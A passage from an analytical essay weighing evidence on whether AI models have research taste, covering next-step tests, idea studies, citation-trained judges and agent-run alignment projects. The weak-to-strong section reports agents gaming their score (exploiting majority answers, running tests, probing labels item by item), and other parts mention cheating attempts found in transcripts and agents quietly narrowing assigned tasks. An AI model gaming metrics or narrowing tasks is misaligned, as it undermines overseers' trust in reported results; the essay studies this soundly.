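This falls below half once q passes about 32 per cent. The model wins 42 per cent of all moments if researchers choose well half the time, and 31 per cent if they choose well three-quarters of the time. Because of the 8-point margin on the first figure alone, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 17 to 42 per cent.

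Nobody has published how often Anthropic's researchers choose well, and the sizes of the two sets don't show it, because they are nearly equal as a result of how Anthropic sampled. Experienced people at a leading laboratory probably make a strong move at least a third of the time, in which case Mythos Preview would have lost to the researcher more often than it won.

The calculation is rough, though. It treats the 20 per cent as Mythos Preview's own rate, but Anthropic gives that figure for its models in general, and the best of them may have done better. It also leaves out ordinary moments, where the researcher's move was neither a detour nor especially good. And it counts wins without accounting for their size. A model that saved ten minutes at each of 64 moments and wasted a day at each of the other 36 would win most of the comparisons but waste far more time than it saved.

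A low win rate matters less if the model only advises. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie quotes Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist to whom Anthropic gave early access to its research tool. He says Claude's list of possible next analyses very often contains the three he had in mind and a couple he hadn't thought of. Some lead nowhere, but he finds that out faster than before. A researcher who chooses among the suggestions gains from any that is better than their own, as long as they can recognise it. If the model runs the investigation alone, no researcher can reject its bad suggestions.

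### What hindsight does to the comparison

Anthropic picked the 129 moments because the researcher had chosen badly. If she had four plausible things to check and picked the worst, a model choosing among the four at random would beat her three times in four. A score of 64 per cent on such moments therefore does not prove better judgement than a researcher's, and 51 per cent does not show equal judgement. The control set has the opposite bias. If she picked the best of the four, a random choice could never beat her, so a model that wins a fifth of these comparisons is either finding next steps better than a strong one or benefiting from the judge's mistakes.

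The human comparison would have been much fairer if Anthropic had shown a second group of its researchers the same 129 openings, without the endings, and asked what they would do. They would probably also have beaten the original choices quite often, because those choices were bad. The model's 64 per cent would look ordinary if these researchers had won 70 per cent of the time, but impressive if they had won 45 per cent.

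Another problem is that the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, whereas nobody had tried the model's proposed step. It was therefore comparing an untested idea with a known failure at detours and with a known success at strong moments. A judge that did little more than follow the outcome would score the models high at detours and low at strong moments, which is roughly the pattern Anthropic found. So the control set is good evidence that the judge doesn't always side with Claude, but it can't show that the judge assessed the proposals well.

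A Carnegie Mellon University experiment, reported by Inc. Russia, offers some evidence on how far to trust an AI judge of research. Nine AI systems attempted 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged the results. Scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case, but about its scientific quality in only around two thirds. The agreement on direction is encouraging for Anthropic's method, although this judge was assessing finished work. It also ranked its own model first when the requirements were slightly relaxed. That ranking may well be right, but it shows why a judge from another company would be better.

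Reading a proposal is also a weak substitute for carrying it out. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a 12-week study in which 936 agents each published a piece of research. Running the agents' code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. A proposed next step can also have problems that appear only when someone tries it. For example, checking the data for duplicates may sound sensible but turn out to take two days.

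The AI company Prime Intellect avoided this problem by letting models run the experiments they chose. The task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, and the company scored each model by how much of that gap it closed. Models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Claude's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest, though no run produced a fundamentally new method. This supports the idea that choosing experiments is a real skill in which models differ. But the final score also depends on execution, so it can't show how much of the lead came from choosing well.

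Claude may also have influenced the human choices in Anthropic's next-step test. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86 per cent of cases, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. The researchers in the next-step test were also working with Claude Code. They probably know its weaknesses better than the analysts did, but some of their detours may still have started as Claude's suggestions. In those cases, a newer model that avoids the detour has outperformed an older model rather than a person.

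### Comparing models over time

Anthropic accepts part of this. It says the test is not a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice could have been better. It uses that choice as a "yardstick" for comparing models over time, and calls the result an early signal.

Comparing the models with each other answers most of the objections about selection. Every model faced the same moments, so the researchers' bad luck can't explain why Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.5. The statistical evidence is adequate but not strong. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on the 13-point difference would be about 12 points. Because the models answered the same questions, comparing them moment by moment would probably give a smaller margin. The gains of 4 or 5 points from one model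 to the next are too small to mean much individually, but the consistent rise across models is harder to attribute to chance.

This measure still has a weakness, because a model can do better at detours just by becoming more inclined to change course. In the benchmark example, a model that always recommended dropping the current idea and looking at the raw data would score well, because the current idea was always about to fail. The same habit would ruin a session that was going well. Distinguishing better judgement from a habit of disagreeing requires each model's score on both sets, but Anthropic gives only a single approximate figure for the control set. If Mythos Preview also did better than Opus 4.5 where the researcher's move was strong, the case for improvement would be much more convincing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of AI forecasts, complains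 that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, though a few more numbers would be enough here.

### From next steps to whole investigations

Even a perfect score on this test would not show how choosing next steps relates to choosing goals. Anthropic argues that everyday research is "largely a chain of these next-step decisions", which makes the test relevant to whether a model could eventually run its own investigation. It adds that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

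This could mean either that research needs few choices of goal, so people could go on making them while models do the rest, or that a model that gets good enough at choosing next steps will become good at choosing goals. The second claim has some theoretical support. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how research makes progress, describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, which is how much the information would improve later decisions. Someone choosing between two experiments asks which would teach her more for the resources it takes, and someone choosing between two projects could ask the same question. If both choices rely on the same feel, a model that gets better at choosing experiments should also get better at choosing projects.

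But the value of information depends on what one wants to do with it. Knowing why a training run crashes, for example, is valuable to someone whose goal requires the run to finish. Models can also learn much less from project choices in training, because the results take so long to arrive.

Every session in Anthropic's test already had a goal. A model asked about a poor benchmark score could have replied that the benchmark was bad and the researcher should stop, but it would almost certainly have lost the comparison, because the test used only sessions that eventually got back on track. A model can do well on the test by recognising that one approach is a dead end, but the test has no cases where the right decision was to give up the question.

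When Anthropic announced the findings, it wrote on X that it was not yet clear that Claude could choose the right problems to work on. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview accelerates AI development with 52x code speedup* collects the posts.

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a biology benchmark, uses the word "taste" in much the same limited way. It defines research taste as the chains of judgement calls that shape an analysis, including which questions the data can support and when to revise the first plan. But each problem comes with a target estimand, the quantity the analysis must estimate, tied to some later decision. Fixing the target makes it possible to mark the answer, but it also means that a model can get full marks for taste without choosing a question.

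The chain argument has a gap even for investigations with a fixed goal. Each trial in Anthropic's test is a single decision that follows a competent researcher's work. A model running its own investigation has to continue from its own earlier choices, including the bad ones. If it got 95 per cent of its decisions right and couldn't recover from errors, it would get through twenty decisions without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. Researchers recover from mistakes by noticing them and going back. How often a model does that may matter more than how good its average step is.

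*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based at Princeton, describes agents failing at this. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to agents with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but then rejected those directions based on poor or synthetic data. They dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. Many of the problems that the experts later found had already appeared in the agents' own AI reviews, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The researchers who had supplied the questions rejected both of the agents' papers.

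There are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents could propose a good direction but couldn't stay with it or return to it, as one would expect if judging the next step and running an investigation are partly separate skills. The goal can also change during a long run without anyone deciding to change it. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, according to Inc. Russia, the systems quietly narrowed their assigned task in 21 of 135 cases.

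More recent claims about next steps are bolder than Anthropic's. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites an October 2026 analysis in which P-Zero contends that AI's "experimental research taste" has passed a human expert baseline. Hall and Myers's own test in political science suggests that this skill doesn't necessarily extend to choosing goals. Graders preferred the study designs of most of 2026's leading models to those of a distinguished scholar, but they mostly rated the models' research questions below the scholar's. The human graders didn't consistently agree about the questions, though, so part of the gap between designs and questions may come from how they were graded.

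People who work with the newest agents also still see a gap between agents and researchers. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a report on OpenAI's November update, lists research judgement and experiment planning among the things agents struggle with. Anthropic tested something close to experiment planning, which is a reason not to take its 64 per cent as evidence that models are generally better than researchers. A Russian report on the same update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that OpenAI's staff think they are still better than the agents at choosing promising directions. One of them, a pre-training specialist, agreed but was not at all sure that this would stay true for long.

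## Can models judge which research ideas will pay off, and can they be trained to?

Next-step tests can't measure how well a model chooses a promising direction, because that choice comes before the investigation starts. Studies of research ideas come closer to measuring it. In these studies, an idea is a short proposal that names a problem, suggests a way to solve it and describes the experiments. The organisers usually fix the topic, so the writer chooses part of the goal and most of the method.

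### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to write one idea each within ten days. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, which all concerned better ways of prompting a language model, for example to reduce bias or improve its mathematics. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a single style, and in a small check experts correctly identified the source only half the time. 79 researchers then reviewed the proposals without knowing their source.

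The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the people's. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation, and it held up in three statistical tests. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but a difference that small could easily be chance. Overall scores were almost equal.

The comparison somewhat favoured the agent, because reviewers were comparing researchers' middling ideas with the agent's top-ranked ones. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, discarded the duplicates and used a ranking model to choose from the rest.

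Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the people's ideas and 24 of the model's. Each researcher chose a topic but received an idea at random, without its author's name. They spent an average of 103 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the finished projects, again blind.

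| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas: before | After | Model's ideas: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell 1.0 to 1.8 points more than scores for the people's ideas on all four measures, and every difference was statistically significant. The model's ideas also ended with lower scores on every measure, though with 43 projects that could be due to chance. Neither group scored well, since even a 4 on the reviewers' overall scale means rejection from a major conference.

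Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work and give credit for experiments that will be too expensive to run. One of the model's ideas was praised for planning to have native speakers rate the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer then complained that there was no human evaluation. Human evaluation was dropped in this way from six of the model's ideas and none of the people's, but scores for the model's ideas still fell more than scores for the people's when Si and colleagues left those six out. Once they had results, reviewers also noticed weak comparisons, high running costs and gains no bigger than a simpler method would have given.

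The agent's selection process may also have contributed. Its ranker chose among hundreds of proposals by how they read, which favours persuasive proposals whether or not their methods work. The human writers each submitted one idea, which did not go through this selection.

Reviewers were not much better at judging the people's ideas. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after someone tried it was 0.16 for the people's ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For excitement about the model's ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. With around twenty ideas in each group, the true correlations could still be moderately positive. But reviewers also disagreed with each other. When Si and colleagues split the 2024 reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on the best and worst quarter of ideas 56 per cent of the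 time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so these experiments are a poor guide to the quality of current models' ideas. They still show that expert opinion of untried ideas is a weak standard for measuring a model's judgement, because a model that matched the reviewers perfectly would have learned mainly what excites them.

### Predicting which method will win

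Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results as the standard instead. They collected conference papers that compared several methods on the same benchmarks. From each paper they took pairs of methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and had a language model summarise each method without its results. The correct answer was the method that won on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

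This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, which human checkers corrected. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended. Wen and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of the training pairs and gave it a search tool that found and summarised older papers.

The resulting system picked the winner in 77 per cent of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 with the search tool but no fine-tuning managed 52 per cent, and reasoning models such as o3 did about as well or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe that as no better than guessing, which is slightly too harsh, because an answer counted only if the model gave it again when the order of the two ideas was reversed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 per cent under that rule, so 52 per cent may reflect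 some skill.

For a human comparison, 25 NLP researchers judged 45 of the pairs. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). This suggests the system is better, but the difference could be luck. Counting only the best expert on each topic, selected using the correct answers, raised the human score to 60 per cent.

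The experts agreed with their own majority 75 per cent of the time. Five people guessing at random would do so 69 per cent of the time, so the experts had little basis for judging these pairs.

A new method usually beats older ones in the paper that introduces it, because it probably wouldn't have been published otherwise. A model could therefore do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Accuracy also changed little when they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. The system slightly favoured longer and more complicated ideas, and they accept that it may rely on other shortcuts they didn't find.

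They also tested the system on 33 unpublished pairs, built from projects that researchers had carried out for the execution study. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method. The system got 21 right. This was the most realistic test, but its result is the least conclusive, because random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

The benchmarks had already set the research goal in each of these pairs. The system can predict which of two jailbreaking methods will succeed more often without assessing whether jailbreaking is worth studying. Its 77 per cent accuracy is evidence that a model can learn to judge methods before anyone tries them.

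### How newer models do

Outside AI research, models are still poor at predicting experimental results. *SciPredict* (2026) tested frontier models' predictions of the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for human specialists. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, so a laboratory couldn't use it to decide which experiments to skip.

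*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the P-Zero analysis that Hall and Myers cite, gives more detail on AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, implemented the experiments. There were eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt. If that attempt needed 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

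Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, which are not adjusted for how much computing a model used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. For each one, the models saw its description and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. The best models' errors were roughly halfway between those of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the lowest error that random variation between runs allows. At the current rate of improvement, models would close 90 per cent of that distance by October 2030.

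So models are improving much faster at finding improvements than at predicting what will work. This is possible because someone with quick feedback can try something, read the result and adjust without much foresight. But weak foresight is a serious limitation for choosing goals, because a laboratory can't run six projects for a year each to find out which one it should have started.

The tasks in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark suit this trial-and-error approach because each ran on one processor and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. On four tasks the researchers hid the scoring rule, so models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks a drop of that size could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn state that the benchmark doesn't measure whether models can pick problems worth solving.

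Another model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published work, and found none with a component new to the literature. It found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs either. None of the human experts' submissions qualified as an invention, which weakens the evidence of a gap. The tasks may not have rewarded invention, or 40 hours of computing may have been too little for it.

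A lack of variety could be a bigger problem than a lack of novelty. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent wrote on each topic were distinct, and it repeated itself more as it went on. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the spread of model-written ideas with the spread in human papers, instead of scoring ideas one at a time. If a laboratory runs thousands of agents on one model, and each takes up the problem the model rates most promising, they may concentrate on a few topics even if every individual choice looks sensible.

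### Learning taste from citations

Comparing methods on a benchmark leaves out whether the problem mattered. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to capture that with citations, the references a paper receives from later papers. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. The impact of a paper *p* is the total number of citations it can expect over time:

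I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year *t*, and E stands for its expected value.

Scientific Judge is a model trained to pick the more cited of two papers. Its training data was drawn from 2.1 million preprints and contained about 720,000 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and a similar date, but one had clearly more citations. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward was 1 for naming the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent.

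The skill carried over to new material. The model scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, published after the training period, and a version trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics and physics. Training helped even when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the model wasn't just recognising famous names.

But Scientific Judge reads titles and abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper normally reveals whether the work succeeded, which someone choosing a project doesn't yet know. The ranker from the 2024 study gives some idea of how much this matters. It distinguished accepted from rejected conference papers 71 per cent of the time, even with the papers recast as proposals, but matched the human reviewers only 53 per cent of the time on ideas that nobody had tried. The two tests differ in other ways, so the use of finished work may explain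 only part of the gap.

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the citation test without special training, which is within the margin of error of the trained model's score. General models may have learned to predict what other researchers will cite. They may also have memorised some of the papers, all of which came out in 2024 or earlier.

Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model to propose ideas. That model reads a paper and writes several follow-up proposals. The judge compares each proposal with all the others, and the proposal's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After training, the 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5 per cent of comparisons against the same model before training.

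Three language models judged those comparisons, and nobody carried out the ideas, a limitation Tong and colleagues acknowledge. It is a serious one because in the execution study, model-written ideas also looked better than people's before they were carried out, but no longer did afterward.

Citation counts also partly reflect how popular a topic is. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, Scientific Judge correctly prefers a paper on an optimisation algorithm, and its reasons include how general and lasting the topic is and how citations build up. Such reasoning is sensible for predicting citations but questionable for deciding what a laboratory should do next, because another project may add least where many people are already working. Scientific Judge's training also treats papers as failures if their importance becomes clear only after a decade. And citations matter little to a company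 that wants to make its training runs more stable.

Two papers from autumn 2026, *TIGER* and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, focus on the taste of individual researchers rather than the community's. That might reduce the influence of fashion, but any one researcher provides far fewer choices to learn from.

### Why coding is so much easier to train

When a developer trains a model to write code, the model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times. Tests score every attempt, including the failed ones, often within seconds. The developer doesn't have to wait to learn whether the program was useful to anyone.

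The execution study's 43 projects produced one label for each idea. They took about 4,400 hours of skilled work and, at the rates Si and colleagues paid, cost roughly $115,000 in wages.

A laboratory would need about 200 pairs of ideas to be reasonably sure of distinguishing a model that picks the better idea 60 per cent of the time from one that guesses. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out the ideas would take about 40,000 hours, or twenty years of one person's work. Wen and colleagues could use 6,000 training pairs only because other researchers had already run the experiments.

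Each of these labels also carries little information. If the instability project from the first section fails, the goal may have been wrong, the method may have been wrong for the right goal, or a bug may have spoiled a good method. The result depends on thousands of decisions and doesn't show which of them to change. Failures in coding can be obscure too, but a programmer can usually change one thing and rerun the program.

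The labels also arrive late. Citations build up over years, and the value of an internal project may not be clear until the model it was meant to improve is in use. A model trained on those outcomes learns which projects were worth starting in, say, 2023, but the field has changed since then and some of those projects would now be pointless.

Training data also lacks outcomes for projects that nobody tried. A model trained only on the proposals that a laboratory funded can learn to rank the kinds of project that managers already like, but it can't learn that they regularly turn down good ones. The published literature has no results for untried projects either, and it leaves out many failed projects because they never become papers.

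Cheap agents could fill some of these gaps. The average Opus 5.5 run on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's, so a laboratory could pay agents to try many ideas it would otherwise reject. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes a way to record such runs. Each record contains the change to the code or settings, the budget and the measured result, and a model uses past records to predict the gain from a new experiment. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives models a similar forecasting task.

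Public leaderboards are another source of labels. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used these labels to fine-tune small models that matched or beat frontier models at forecasting which idea would do better. It proposes using such forecasters to reward research agents, though it hasn't yet established how much they help in producing ideas.

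All of these methods first choose a measure of success, then use it to produce their labels. So training data is growing fastest where someone has already decided what counts as better, and that decision is a large part of choosing the goal.

### Will scaling supply it?

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. It notes that models once failed at explaining why a joke is funny, solving linguistic riddles, and theory of mind (working out what others think and want).

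The same document also describes the opposite possibility, that more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that this might need a new design to replace the Transformer. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving. But it says it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the ability to choose which problems to work on.

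The comparison with jokes fits some parts of research taste better than others. People have written down countless explanations of jokes, and a reader can tell immediately whether one is right. Decades of published results have made predicting which of two methods will win a little like this. Choosing what to study lacks both a large written record and a quick way to check the answer. Recognising an important paper is also a different skill from proposing the project behind it, much as explaining a joke differs from writing a funny one.

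Still, several of these findings support Anthropic's suggestion. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 52 to 77 per cent without changing its architecture. The same training raised the older, weaker GPT-3.5 only from 45 to 54 per cent, which suggests that general ability and up-to-date knowledge help a model learn from the examples. Size also helped in Tong and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy after training rose within one family of models from 62 per cent for the smallest to 82 per cent for the largest.

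Tong and colleagues say that human researchers develop taste through long experience, and Owen's interviewees said something similar about writing the code oneself. The experts in Wen and colleagues' test averaged nearly nineteen papers each but did no better than chance. Experience evidently doesn't help much when the task is to read two summaries for nine minutes and pick the winner. It may help far more with one's own project, where a researcher knows what has already failed and why.

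On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. This habit seems to come from experience. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for improvement.

When the two researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon a run. This suggests that such a habit may not need a new architecture. The model's multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the margin of error includes no gain.

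For judging methods and experiments, the evidence favours Anthropic's view. Models are improving, and training on outcomes helps. The evidence on choosing goals is much weaker. Citation prediction is the closest test of that ability, but it starts from finished papers, and the 129-moment test starts from investigations that already had a goal.

If the obstacle is a shortage of outcomes to learn from, replacing the Transformer would help only if the new architecture could learn from far fewer examples. People may already do this. A researcher finishes perhaps a few dozen projects in a career, so if researchers do learn from experience which problems to choose, they learn it from less data than any of these training methods uses.

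## Who chose the question in recent research carried out by AI agents?

In 2026, agents carried out several research projects that lasted days, with money to spend on experiments. In each one, people or agents had to choose the problem, set the measure of success, choose the method, and judge the result. A headline that AI made a discovery can be accurate even if people did three of these four things.

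### Weak teachers and strong students

In its June report, Anthropic presented one such project as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The project concerned AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so researchers study a stand-in called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model, the teacher, takes the human's place and labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to perform as well as it would have with correct labels.

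Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is how well the teacher does on its own, and the strong ceiling is how well the student does after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a method that brings the student to 65 per cent scores 0.25, and one that brings it to 80 per cent scores 1.

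The agents proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained the models and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They shared findings on a forum. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000.

Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result is therefore strong evidence of what $18,000 of agent time can buy, but much weaker evidence of how agents compare with researchers who have the same freedom.

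People chose the problem that the agents worked on. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the company deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure that the models could optimise. The project was therefore open-ended in its method but not its goal. Wen and colleagues argue that handing well-specified problems to agents frees researchers for the vaguer and riskier ones that most need human judgement.

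The agents chose most of the method, but people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. One direction, for example, was to try tools for examining a model's internals, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight. When the researchers left these directions out, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. Their final PGR was a little under 0.7, still almost three times the human baseline.

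Wen and colleagues suggest that researchers may need diversity more than taste, if taste just means picking the directions that end up scoring best. Anthropic adds that agents running many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with good taste would have found. But in the more successful version of the experiment, people supplied the diversity. Results were much worse when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas clustered in a few areas, and many that sounded principled failed when the agents tried them, as happened in the studies of research ideas. The agents did well by running experiments and reacting to the scores, which is possible only where a score exists.

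The server scored the results automatically, but people had to check how the agents had earned their scores. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always pick that answer. On coding problems, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs against tests and read off the result. Agents also worked out the correct labels for individual test items by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours.

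The researchers disqualified these entries. Each satisfied the measure, and its only flaw was that nobody could learn anything from it about supervising a stronger model, which was the research goal. The PGR was a stand-in for that goal, so people were still needed after the experiments began, to notice when an entry satisfied the measure without advancing the goal.

Agents could also make unlimited submissions and keep whatever happened to score well on the test data, so the 0.97 may be partly luck. Performance on new tasks is a better guide. With some adjustment of settings, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

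Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. In its summary, the company calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78, well below the best. They tested only this idea, and they suspect that they set up the trial poorly. The failure is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the agents' discoveries carry over to large models, but it doesn't show that the best method would have failed too.

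### Ten failures with a benchmark for each

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger project of the same kind. Claude worked on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. They included deception, privacy violations, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and data, trained a model, tested it and repeated the process.

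A method's score was the percentage it closed of the "safety gap", the difference between the model's starting score and a perfect one. Each failure typically had three to five public benchmarks. Anthropic ruled out methods that damaged the model's general abilities and forbade Claude from copying its own good behaviour into the model. A second agent enforced these rules by reading every proposed method before it ran.

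Claude closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had practised on.

People again chose the problems and the measures, and the available measures limited the choice of problems. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. Each agent in this project started with a failure that people could already measure, so it could not decide, as a researcher could, that an unmeasured failure was the most dangerous and spend a year building a benchmark for it.

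Anthropic also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours to devise methods. On deception, proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap, while Claude averaged 85 per cent over several runs. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run. Anthropic therefore treats the result mainly as support for having Claude find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

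One of the six human proposals may have done far better than the average suggests. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method on deception performed 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. If that figure uses the same scale as the averages, the best human proposal closed around 70 per cent of the gap, and the other five averaged only about 10. One person's untested idea would then have come close to what Claude reached after more than a hundred scored attempts. With six people, that could be luck. But a laboratory that can't try everything needs the judgement to pick a good approach before seeing any results, and averaging the scores of six researchers is a poor way to detect that ability.

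The agents mostly converged on methods that researchers already favoured, then improved them through repeated trials. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents found a better way to produce those answers. The standard approach is to ask for them in a prompt, but Claude used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations while it writes.

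The 98 per cent figure shows how narrow the search was, although starting from a technique that works is reasonable, and a human engineer with a known fault to fix would probably do the same. Agents that rely this heavily on the literature for their methods might also rely on it for their problems, and so take up what other researchers already consider important. We can't tell from this project whether they would, because the agents had no choice of problem.

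The most practical part of the project responds to the doubts raised in April about larger models. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of the company's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it notes that its evaluations are only proxies for how a model behaves in the world.

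AI systems also did more of the judging than in April. The benchmarks produced the scores, and Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work for cheating and found attempts in 39 (2.4 per cent). Anthropic's staff still decided what would count as cheating and whether these benchmarks were worth improving on.

### When the authors of the question mark the answer

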